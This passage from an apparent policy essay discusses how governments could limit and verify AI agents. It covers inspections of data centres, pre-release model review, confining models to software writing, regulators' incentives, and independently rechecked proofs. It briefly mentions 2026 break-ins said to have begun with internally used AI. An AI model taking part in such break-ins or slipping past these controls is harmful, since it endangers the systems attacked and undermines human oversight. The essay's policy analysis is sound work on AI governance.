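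Limiting AI agents internationally would require an agreement that countries could verify. A country can give others a program and its proof to recheck, but it has no similar way to prove that it isn't running agents in another data centre. Inspectors would need access to the data centres, or hardware with built-in checks like those Tegmark and Omohundro propose. ARIA has already moved away from plans that depend on early international agreement.

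In 2026, the US government took up pre-release review for leading models. Reviewers examine a model before the public gets it, but once it is released, customers can let it act directly. A building-only rule would instead limit what the model does in use. Review is easier to enforce because it involves only a few developers and happens before a known event, the release. But reviewers can test only a sample of what a general model might do, and a review tied to release does little about AI that a developer uses internally, which is where the 2026 break-ins began. Regulators could combine the two controls by having reviewers clear a model for confined software writing first and for direct action only later.

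### What regulators have to gain or lose

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes growing doubts about whether European regulators have the resources to enforce the AI Act. Explicit programs would make part of that job easier. A tax official who knows nothing about neural networks can still read a plain-English specification of a tax program and notice a missing exemption. Specialists must then confirm that the formal version has the same meaning, but several agencies could share them.

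Fear of blame may discourage officials from approving auditable programs. If an approved program later causes harm, journalists can print the faulty rule and ask why nobody noticed it. An official who approved a general model because it did well in tests can reply that nobody could have predicted the failure. Rejecting a useful program carries little risk for the official, since the people it would have helped rarely find out. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by defining exactly what an approval certifies. For example, officials might be responsible for rechecking the proof and publishing the specification, but not for requirements that no one raised during a public consultation.

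Governments also worry about falling behind, and the Commission dropped its liability proposal partly to make Europe more competitive. Rules that only add costs are vulnerable to this pressure, but companies have a reason to defend rules that save them money, such as the aviation rules that give credit for proofs.

If companies supplied proofs that outsiders can recheck, a regulator with a small staff could verify a company's claim on an ordinary computer. A regulator in another country could rerun the check instead of repeating the whole approval process.

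But an outsider needs a program's code to recheck a proof about it, and companies often want to keep their code secret. The Cyber Resilience Act requires authorities to protect source code they obtain during inspections. One compromise would be to publish the specification and let several independent auditors recheck the code and proof in confidence. The public would have to trust that the company did not control all of those auditors, but anyone could read what the program must do and object if the specification left out something that mattered to them.
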